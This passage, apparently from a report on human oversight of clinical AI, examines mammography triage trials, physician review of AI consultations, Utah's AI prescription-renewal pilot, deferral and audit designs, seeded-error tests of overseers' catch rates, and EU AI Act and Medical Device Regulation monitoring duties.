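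*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in other programmes. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced. Neither study assigned women at random, so the Swedish trial remains the strongest evidence.

### Better outcomes without understanding

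In the Swedish trial, software, radiologists and reading rules together worked better than two radiologists without AI. The trial didn't test whether the radiologists knew why a mammogram had received its score, and they didn't need to know. The interim analysis shows how informative the score alone was.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
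|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

A radiologist who knows these rates should read the same shadow differently in different groups. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In the highest-risk group, where radiologists found one cancer in every 14 women, the shadow raises the probability of cancer to about 61%. In the lowest-risk group, where they found one in about 5,000, the probability rises to about 0.4%. The example assumes the score does not already reflect the shadow, so the real difference would be smaller. But it shows how radiologists can make better decisions by knowing where a model is reliable, without knowing how it works.

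Lång and colleagues intended this, writing that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman, and a low score to make them less willing. The Swedish trial thus used automation bias, which the AI Act treats as a danger, to improve screening. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harm, since false alarms did not increase, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software over time.

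The radiologists did overrule the software in one direction. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women it had labelled extra high risk, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. If they had also recalled the other 301, and none of them had cancer, the false-positive rate would have been about 2.3% instead of 1.5%. To judge whether the radiologists were right to dismiss these flags, we would also need to know how many of the 301 women later developed cancer.

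There is less evidence that the radiologists caught cancers the software had missed. They found six cancers among the 30,464 women with the lowest scores, and some of those women may have been recalled because they had reported a lump. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would find one cancer in this group about every 100 hours. People tend to miss rare targets, so radiologists are least likely to catch the software's misses in this group. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

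### Reviewing a consultation that an AI has held

A language model may talk to the patient before any clinician does. Google's 2025 study of physician oversight tested this arrangement with a version of AMIE, its experimental diagnostic chatbot. AMIE asked patients about their symptoms but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then sent a summary, possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message to a primary care physician, who could edit them and decided what the patient would hear. The physician could do this hours later.

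This design is still a gate. The physician can catch an unsafe plan or a summary that contradicts the conversation, but is less likely to notice a question that AMIE should have asked and didn't. The physician also cannot examine the patient or hear hesitation in an answer, though they can ask for a follow-up.

The researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restriction, in 60 simulated text consultations with actors. AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans. The final decisions after physician review were also better, and reviewing took less time than a full consultation had in earlier work. The researchers acknowledge that the human groups probably looked worse than they are because they were not used to taking a history without giving advice.

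Better final decisions could reflect better drafts. As in the Swedish trial, the outcome shows that the arrangement can work, but not how many of the AI's errors the overseer would catch. Unlike many reviewers of AI summaries, the physician can check the draft against the original conversation. But they still have to read that conversation, and a hospital that adopts this design to save time will want them to read quickly.

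### Where case-by-case authorisation ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a proposal published in November, distinguishes five levels of autonomy mainly by who authorises an action and when. The table gives an example of each.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provides information | Summarises a patient's chart |
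| A1: advisory decision support | Suggests a decision | Offers a second opinion on a diagnosis |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a clinician must authorise | Drafts a prescription renewal for a physician to approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no authorisation of each case | Sends a routine renewal straight to the pharmacy |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes | Adjusts a patient's drugs over several months |

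A2 is the highest level at which a clinician authorises each case. Liu and Liu require this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so approving by reflex would not be enough. At A3, the clinician or hospital has agreed in advance to a type of action, and nobody approves individual actions. Liu and Liu stress that moving up the scale is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

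The scale applies to a particular task and action, not to a whole product. In the Swedish trial, the software only advised radiologists on whom to recall, which is A1. But it also determined which women's mammograms only one radiologist would read, and radiologists didn't approve these choices case by case. That task looks more like A3, even though a radiologist read every mammogram.

Utah's draft law makes nearly the same main distinction. An "assistive" system could take no clinical action without a provider's decision. Systems that act before a provider reviews the case could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits. In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

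### Models that pass uncertain cases to a clinician

A model can also handle the cases it is confident about and defer the rest to a clinician. Doctronic's system defers when it detects something unusual or is uncertain, according to Medical Economics (2026). TechTarget reports that in the Utah results, the system passed 28% of requests to a physician without recommending renewal. Once the system handles the other requests alone, physicians will see only the deferred ones before the patient gets the drug.

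The clinician's job is then a handover. They decide the deferred cases themselves, and they cannot catch any error in a case the model keeps. Let $q$ be the share of cases that the model defers, $e_k$ its error rate on the cases it keeps, and $h_d$ the clinician's error rate on the deferred ones. The overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_k + q\,h_d$$

In the earlier example of confidence scores, a model made 16 errors in 800 outputs at 98% confidence and 40 errors in 200 outputs at 80% confidence. If it defers the 200 to a clinician who errs in 10% of them, 20 errors replace the model's 40, and the total falls from 56 to 36. But cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. If the clinician errs in 25% of them, the total rises to 66. Deferral reduces total errors only if the clinician errs in fewer than 20% of the deferred cases, whatever their error rate on other cases.

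The 16 confident errors get through in either case, and so would a confident answer about a patient the model wasn't designed for. Deferring more cases would catch more errors but save the clinician less time.

The 28% figure measures how often Doctronic's system deferred, but not whether it deferred the right cases. A hospital could check by having clinicians review a random sample of the cases the system did not defer. Without this review, clinicians see only the errors that the system was designed to predict.

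### Review after the fact and sampled audits

In the second phase of Utah's pilot, physicians are to review the AI's renewals for the next 1,000 patients only after it has made them, according to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems. Pharmacists can tell which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a physician, so they have a chance to stop a mistake before the patient receives the drug.

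Late review can still protect patients when harm is slow and reversible. A physician who discovers within a few days that a patient should stop taking a blood-pressure drug can phone the patient, who may have taken only a few more tablets. A review that late would not help a patient whose stroke was missed. Utah has limited the pilot to tasks where mistakes are relatively easy to correct, and the AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

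The first phase covers 250 patients, according to Healthesystems, or 250 decisions in each class of drug, according to Medical Economics. The difference matters because 250 decisions spread across 192 drugs would provide almost no evidence about most of them. Even if physicians found no serious error in 250 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The state replied that physicians review every recommendation in phase one, but the pilot is designed to phase out that safeguard.

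Price, the law professor who thinks current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians, would go further. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited tasks, and training and support to do them. A hospital might ask a doctor to explain a result kindly to the patient or to check its accuracy, but the hospital should say which. In the long term, according to The Regulatory Review, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that works with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to audit random samples of its outputs once it is in use.

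Price's main argument is about patients who have no access to a specialist. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check it, Price told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool". Patients without a specialist might otherwise get no examination, so an unsupervised model could leave them better off even if it makes more errors than a specialist would. The argument is much weaker in a hospital where a specialist is available.

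The audits in Price's scheme could detect a decline that no treating clinician would notice, but they would do little for individual patients. If an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes 10 serious errors, auditors who check a random 5% have about a 40% chance of seeing any of the errors, and each affected patient has a 5% chance of having their case reviewed. Auditors could improve these odds by checking more of the riskier cases, such as patients who take several drugs.

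None of the trials above tested Price's proposed long-term plan. The Swedish results suggest that a programme might begin with mammograms scored 1 to 7. If nobody had read these, the AI group in the interim analysis would have needed about two-thirds fewer readings, and the screening would have missed at most 6 of the 244 cancers it found. A health service would have to decide whether saving the radiologists' time justified missing cancer in up to six women.

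The medical informatics association AMIA shares Price's doubts about the present system but rejects this remedy. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* state that "clinician checks output" is not enough, because a clinician has too little information in a single encounter. AMIA would add oversight of how developers design a tool, how hospitals approve it and how they monitor it afterwards. It still wants qualified people to make the final clinical choices, and it wants stricter regulation of systems that leave little room for human intervention.

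Utah's draft law would not count reviewing a sample of outputs, or reviewing outputs after they reach the patient, as meaningful review. It would allow systems without meaningful review under a state agreement, but would make whoever controls them, including the developer, liable for malpractice as a health care provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Someone would therefore be answerable for an autonomous system without a clinician having to sign off on decisions they never saw.

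None of the designs in the table lets the overseer understand how an opaque model reached a particular output, though some use knowledge of where the model is reliable.

| Design | What the overseer sees and does | Errors the overseer can catch | Evidence | What the design provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every output | Sees the output and approves or rejects it | Those that conflict with the record or the clinician's memory, if there is time to check | Mixed: doctors caught most unsupported additions to discharge documents but few wrongly expanded abbreviations | A name on the record, and sometimes error-catching |
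| Independent reading before or after the AI | Judges the case, then compares answers | Those on which the clinician and the model disagree | Third reader helped in mammography; physicians improved in Everett and colleagues' trial but did not beat the model | Error-catching without understanding, and the clinician's own reasons |
| AI sorts cases into lighter and heavier review | Reads every case, knowing its risk score | Mainly false alarms; missed cancers are very rare in the low-risk group | Large randomised trial with more cancers found and 44% fewer readings | Better outcomes and use of the model's known reliability, but an unknown catch rate |
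| Physician reviews an AI's consultation | Reads the conversation and draft plan, then edits or approves | Contradictions and unsafe plans, but few unasked questions | Google's simulated consultations with actors | A responsible physician and some error-catching |
| AI defers uncertain cases | Decides only the deferred cases | Errors the model would probably have made on those cases | Utah reported how often its system deferred, but not how well it chose | A handover, with no check on confident errors |
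| Review of every output afterwards | Checks decisions that have already taken effect | Those found before slow or reversible harm occurs | Planned for the second phase of Utah's pilot | Late error-catching |
| Autonomous operation with sampled audits | Examines a sample of past outputs | Patterns across many patients, but few individual errors | A proposal by Price, not yet tested in a trial | Knowledge of the model's reliability, and an answerable organisation if the law names one |

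## How a manufacturer and a hospital could show that oversight works

Most of the designs above have an unknown catch rate, and no law requires anyone to measure it. To sell a high-risk device in the EU, a manufacturer prepares technical documentation for a notified body, a private organisation that national authorities have authorised to certify products. Notified bodies currently check this documentation against the Medical Device Regulation. From August 2028 they will also have to check it against the AI Act's oversight duty, unless lawmakers change that duty first.

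### What the file can prove

The manufacturer's evidence about oversight consists mainly of the instructions for use, interface features, training materials and usability tests. The hospital adds training records and logs of overrides once it is using the device.

Usability tests come closest to watching overseers at work. Manufacturers usually follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for designing medical devices that are safe to use. The manufacturer describes who will use the device and where, lists the mistakes users might make and the harm they could cause, and improves the interface through small trial runs. In a final evaluation, typical users work through the tasks in which a mistake could be dangerous. For the stroke software, the manufacturer might check that radiologists notice a notification, open the right scan and understand that an unflagged scan may still show an infarct.

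Usability tests are good at exposing confusing screens. The FDA suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users. With 15 participants, a mistake that one user in five would make has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but a mistake that one in 20 would make has only a 54% chance. The manufacturer could also show participants wrong outputs from the AI and count how many they catch. IEC 62366-1 allows this but sets no minimum share that participants must catch.

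| Evidence | Does it show that oversight is possible? | Does it show that overseers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Partly: overseers can learn the model's limits if they read them | No |
| Override and stop controls | Yes | No |
| Training records | Partly: staff attended | No: trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial still did worse with flawed advice |
| Override logs | Yes: overseers do sometimes disagree | Only if someone checks who was right |
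| Usability test with correct outputs only | Yes | No |
| Usability test that includes wrong outputs | Yes | Yes, in a simulation |
| Seeded-error test in normal work | Yes | Yes, for errors like those planted |

For devices in Classes IIa and IIb, a notified body examines the documentation of only a sample of the manufacturer's devices, so it may not read the file for a particular product. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, these sampling rules still apply to devices that contain AI.

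### The guidance and the unfinished standard

In June 2025, MDCG published MDCG 2025-6, its guidance on how the AI Act and the device regulations fit together. MDCG wants manufacturers to keep a single set of documents for both laws and to expand their existing processes where the AI Act adds requirements. According to OpenRegulatory's explanation of the guidance, manufacturers' usability and training work should cover the overseer's competence, authority to intervene or override, AI literacy and protection against automation bias.

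The guidance also treats oversight as a way of controlling risk. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must control risk first by making the design itself safe, then by adding protective features such as alarms, and only then by relying on warnings and training. A manufacturer that followed this order would withhold a model's least reliable outputs before asking clinicians to be careful. But the guidance is not binding, and it doesn't specify what share of a model's errors notified bodies should expect clinicians to catch.

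The German standards body published a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. The committee now has to address the comments on the oversight draft and may then be able to publish the standard quickly. The European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that drafts for the AI Act can skip the final vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

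If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the duties it covers. This would make certification more predictable but may not show whether overseers catch errors. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service and is not specific to any sector. Because the standard must also suit other products, such as hiring software, it is unlikely to specify how many of the infarcts missed by an AI system overseers must catch.

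### A seeded-error test, step by step

In a seeded-error test, an organisation plants known errors and measures how often reviewers catch them. Neely, a writer on AI governance, recommends such a test for any organisation that relies on human review, along with thresholds at which the machine must defer (Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*). Neely argues that an untested review step is only a formality. Many of the experiments described above used planted errors, but a hospital would plant them during normal work, which would make the result more relevant and the test harder to run.

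The hospital first has to choose realistic errors, and the best source is the model's own past mistakes. For the stroke software, these would be old scans on which it missed an infarct or flagged one that wasn't there, with the diagnosis confirmed by later scans. Errors that staff invent are often too crude, like the extreme drug doses in the intensive care simulation. Past mistakes can also mislead, because a hospital mostly knows about the ones its overseers caught. It should include errors found in other ways, such as through a random audit or because the patient came back.

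The hospital then has to hide the planted errors among ordinary outputs and keep them rare. Suppose overseers approve 200 outputs a day from a model that errs in 5% of cases. If the hospital plants an error in one of every 100 outputs, the share of wrong outputs rises only to about 6%, and planting 30 errors takes 15 working days. Planting them more often would be faster but would probably overstate the catch rate, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

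The overseers should see the planted cases on their usual screens, with their usual workload. As soon as an overseer signs off a planted case, the software should reveal that it was planted and stop the result from going any further. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real.

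The hospital calculates the catch rate by counting the planted errors that overseers corrected. A planted error doesn't count if the overseer noticed it but replaced it with another mistake.

To estimate the wrongful override rate, a panel of specialists needs to re-examine only the ordinary outputs that overseers overturned. Suppose overseers overturned 105 of the 2,970 ordinary outputs, and the panel finds that 45 of those 105 had been correct. If the model errs in 5% of cases, about 2,820 of the ordinary outputs were correct, so the wrongful override rate is 45 out of 2,820, or about 1.6%.

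Before the test starts, the hospital should decide which results would make it redesign the check. At a wrongful override rate of 1.6%, overseers must catch more than about 30% of the model's errors to remove more errors than they add. The hospital might reasonably demand more, since checking also takes time. If the overseers fall short, the hospital could give them longer for each case, change what they see, add a second reader or have the model withhold its least certain outputs. It would then have to repeat the test with new errors.

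### How many planted errors are enough

If overseers catch 12 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed catch rate $\hat c$ in $n$ planted errors, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat c + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

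where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 of 30, it runs from about 25% to 58%.

| Planted errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval | Working days needed, at two planted errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% | 15 |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% | 50 |
| 300 | 120 | 40% | 35% to 46% | 150 |

A test with 30 errors can expose a very weak check. A hospital that required a catch rate of 60% could conclude that its overseers fall short, because the whole interval lies below 60%. A hospital that required 50% could not yet tell whether its overseers meet the requirement. It would have to plant more errors, and should decide how many in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good would overstate the catch rate. Passing the test is much harder than failing it, because overseers would have to catch at least 24 of 30 errors to show that their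 true rate is above 60%.

The hospital also needs to know whether the check does more good than harm. On the figures above, overseers remove 20 errors in every 1,000 cases and add about 15, a net gain of about 5. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the true effect could range from a net 5 errors added to a net 15 removed. With 300 planted errors in 30,000 outputs, the range would narrow to a net 2 to 8 errors removed.

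Thirty errors are far too few to judge individual overseers. If ten overseers see three errors each and each has a true catch rate of 40%, about two of the ten will catch none by chance. Different kinds of error also need separate samples, since overseers may be good at catching one kind and poor at another, as the emergency doctors were with discharge documents.

### Patient safety, consent and staff who spot the tests

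The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. Old scans under invented identities are fairly safe, because no treatment depends on them. A false draft letter about a real patient is much riskier, since someone might send it if the software failed to block it. Inventing the patient would avoid that risk, but a doctor would immediately notice that the patient doesn't exist and recognize the test. For letters and treatment plans, a simulation may therefore be the only acceptable test.

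Even a harmless planted case takes radiologists' time away from real ones. For example, a planted stroke flag would move an old scan ahead of waiting patients' scans. The hospital could avoid this by planting flags only when the queue is short, but it would then learn nothing about how overseers perform when they are busy.

Staff should know that tests take place and what the hospital will do with the results, but they should not know when a test is happening. If a missed error can lead to discipline, overseers will protect themselves by overturning more outputs, including correct ones. The tests also raise the issue of patients' consent. Reusing old scans without names raises data protection questions that hospitals already face in teaching and research. Deliberately altering an output about a patient in current care is closer to an experiment on that patient, and should at least need approval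 from an ethics committee.

Overseers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. An old scan may come from a scanner that the hospital has replaced, or lack the earlier images that a real patient would have. After each test period, the hospital can check for this by asking overseers to guess which cases in a mixed set were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

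Overseers who know about the tests may be more alert at all times. This would distort a one-off test, but if the hospital keeps planting errors at a low rate all year, the extra alertness becomes part of normal work and patients would benefit. The tests would also give overseers regular feedback, which reduced the decline in attention in Mackworth's clock test.

A simulation avoids most of these problems. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, suggests training clinicians on past cases from periods when a model's performance got worse, such as when fewer and fewer of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were correct. Such sessions are safe and cheap, but the participants know to look for errors, so they probably perform better than they would on an ordinary day.

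### Monitoring across cases

A seeded-error test measures how well overseers catch errors, but the model's performance can also decline slowly. A single clinician cannot see this decline, so someone has to look for it in pooled data.

The quickest method is to monitor the model's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose a hospital group scans 400 heads a day and one in ten shows an infarct. The stroke software at its first setting would raise about 93 flags a day. If a new scanner increased false flags from 16% to 22% of normal scans, the total would rise to about 115, and the group would notice within days. But counting flags is a poor way to detect missed infarcts, which are the more dangerous failure. If the miss rate doubled from 11% to 22%, the total would fall by only about 4 flags a day, which could take weeks to distinguish from chance.

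*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate on average while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or in one group of patients. It recommends tracking override rates and calibration as well as accuracy, and being able to return to the previous version after an update. But small groups are hard to monitor because each contains few confirmed cases. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says researchers still have to work out, among other things, how to monitor such groups and which measurements should trigger action.

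A trigger is hard to choose, as one example shows. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 scored an average of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of AI in hospitals. A hospital that saw 0.66 could reasonably either suspect a fault or do nothing.

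A change in the override rate is ambiguous for another reason. If overseers used to overturn 6% of outputs and now overturn 1%, the model may have improved or the overseers may have stopped checking. A regular seeded-error test can tell these apart, because overseers would catch a smaller share of the planted errors only if they had stopped checking.

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has all the necessary data. The manufacturer knows what it changed in the latest version and hears complaints from many hospitals, but usually doesn't learn what happened to the patients. The hospital has the biopsies and later scans but can't see whether other hospitals have the same problem. Some outcomes also take a long time to learn. A follow-up scan may confirm an infarct within days, but a cancer that everyone missed may take years to appear.

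Hospitals do much less monitoring than this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This doesn't quite support Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, because a hospital may have a mechanism that the published study leaves out. Also, with only 12 studies, even if they were a random sample, more than a fifth of all deployments could have such a mechanism.

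The same systematic review cites a larger survey of a national sample of US hospitals. In 2024, 58.1% of them monitored AI after introducing it, but most of those had no continuous way to detect a decline in performance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence about monitoring in live use, and most of that evidence came from radiology and from richer countries.

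Part of the reason may be that developers get no advice to involve clinicians at this stage. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after sale. Hospitals can't assume that earlier testing has made this monitoring unnecessary. Lunde (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

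### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines what both EU laws would require of a system that checks prostate MRI scans for cancer likely to need treatment. ("SaMD" is software as a medical device.) If the system rules this out with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. Radiologists read all the other scans. The paper is a legal analysis of a hypothetical workflow, so it contains no results from patients.

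The system belongs to Class III, the highest risk class for devices. Before selling it, the manufacturer has to build in controls for overriding a result and sending a scan to a radiologist, set a cautious threshold for ruling out cancer, and make the software log its decisions automatically. Shojaei and colleagues propose that the logs record the confidence score, the model version, the scanner settings and any override. The manufacturer also needs a plan for collecting data after the sale and must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

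The hospital then has to find someone who can oversee the scans that the system rules out, because an override button is no use if nobody opens the scan. Shojaei and colleagues divide the task among people who already deal with the patient. The MRI operator can send a blurred scan to a radiologist, and urologists and pathologists can report cancers found later. Radiologists can read a random sample of the ruled-out scans, and staff can record each override with a brief reason in the existing imaging software.

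Of these checks, only the random sample covers scans nobody has complained about, and in a single hospital it can easily miss errors. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% reduction in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage. A hospital with 1,000 prostate scans a year might therefore rule out about 125 without a radiologist. If 2 of those 125 men had a significant cancer, a random sample of 12 scans would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one of their scans.

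The hospital could instead have radiologists read all 125 in the first year. This would take no more work than the old way of working, although Shojaei and colleagues rightly object that reading every case would defeat the purpose of the system in the long run. If the radiologists found no missed cancers, the true rate would probably be below about 2.4%. Radiologists can also miss cancers on MRI, so this result would be only as reliable as their reading.

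Suppose biopsies later find cancer in several men whose scans the system had cleared. The hospital must tell the manufacturer and the authority at once, and preserve the scans, outputs and logs. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or a patient's health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated. It then investigates and submits a final report. If it finds that the system misses cancers on scans from one type of scanner, it must send users a safety notice, and the hospital should have radiologists read all scans from that type of scanner until the manufacturer corrects the system.

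Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to avoid local fixes during the investigation, because changes could destroy evidence. A hospital should still be able to suspend the rule-out function, since suspending it protects patients without changing the model.

The Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in minor problems, though the AI Act has no such rule. Shojaei and colleagues give the example of a system that increasingly gives low-confidence outputs for obvious, advanced cancers. Radiologists would still read those scans, so patients might not be harmed, but the trend could reveal a fault before the system starts ruling out cancers. The manufacturer will learn of the trend only if radiologists record what they see.

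Shojaei and colleagues call human oversight a central but potentially ambiguous requirement of the AI Act. It could mean verifying individual outputs or making sure the system as a whole is working. Only the second is feasible for the ruled-out scans, so the evidence for it would have to come from samples, logs and later diagnoses rather than signatures.

### What a small hospital can afford

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations, and their worries included cost and logistics. They offer a ten-step plan that begins with an inventory of the hospital's AI systems. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, points out that monitoring is rarely funded and even less often mandatory.

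A small hospital is short of cases as well as money. If its doctors approve 20 outputs a day and one in 100 is a planted error, planting 30 errors takes 150 working days. Ten such hospitals running the same test together would need 15 working days and could divide the work. If each planted case takes five minutes and two specialists each spend ten minutes on each of 105 overturned outputs, the test takes 37.5 hours of staff time, or less than four hours per hospital.

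Preparing the cases and connecting them to the hospitals' software would cost more, so it makes sense for a regional network or the manufacturer to do it once for everyone. Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the errors, because the manufacturer has an interest in a good result. Pooling also helps with audits. If 40 hospitals each checked 12 of the prostate scans that the system had ruled out, and none of the 480 showed a missed cancer, the average miss rate among ruled-out scans would probably be below about 0.6%, although one hospital with an unusual scanner could still have a much higher rate.

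Small hospitals can also use documents that other hospitals have written. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an English hospital trust turned its experience with fracture-detection software and an AI-supported prostate MRI pathway into a checklist for other NHS organisations. Developing it took specialists in clinical safety, data science, information governance and several other fields, most of whom a small hospital doesn't employ. Shojaei and colleagues suggest adding the AI Act's duties to hospitals' existing routines for reporting problems with medical devices.

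Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that in a small practice, the deployer and the user may be the same person. A doctor working alone can't test herself with hidden errors, so an outside body would have to run the test. Until one does, she can choose tools whose outputs she can check against the patient, and avoid those that would close a case without her seeing it.
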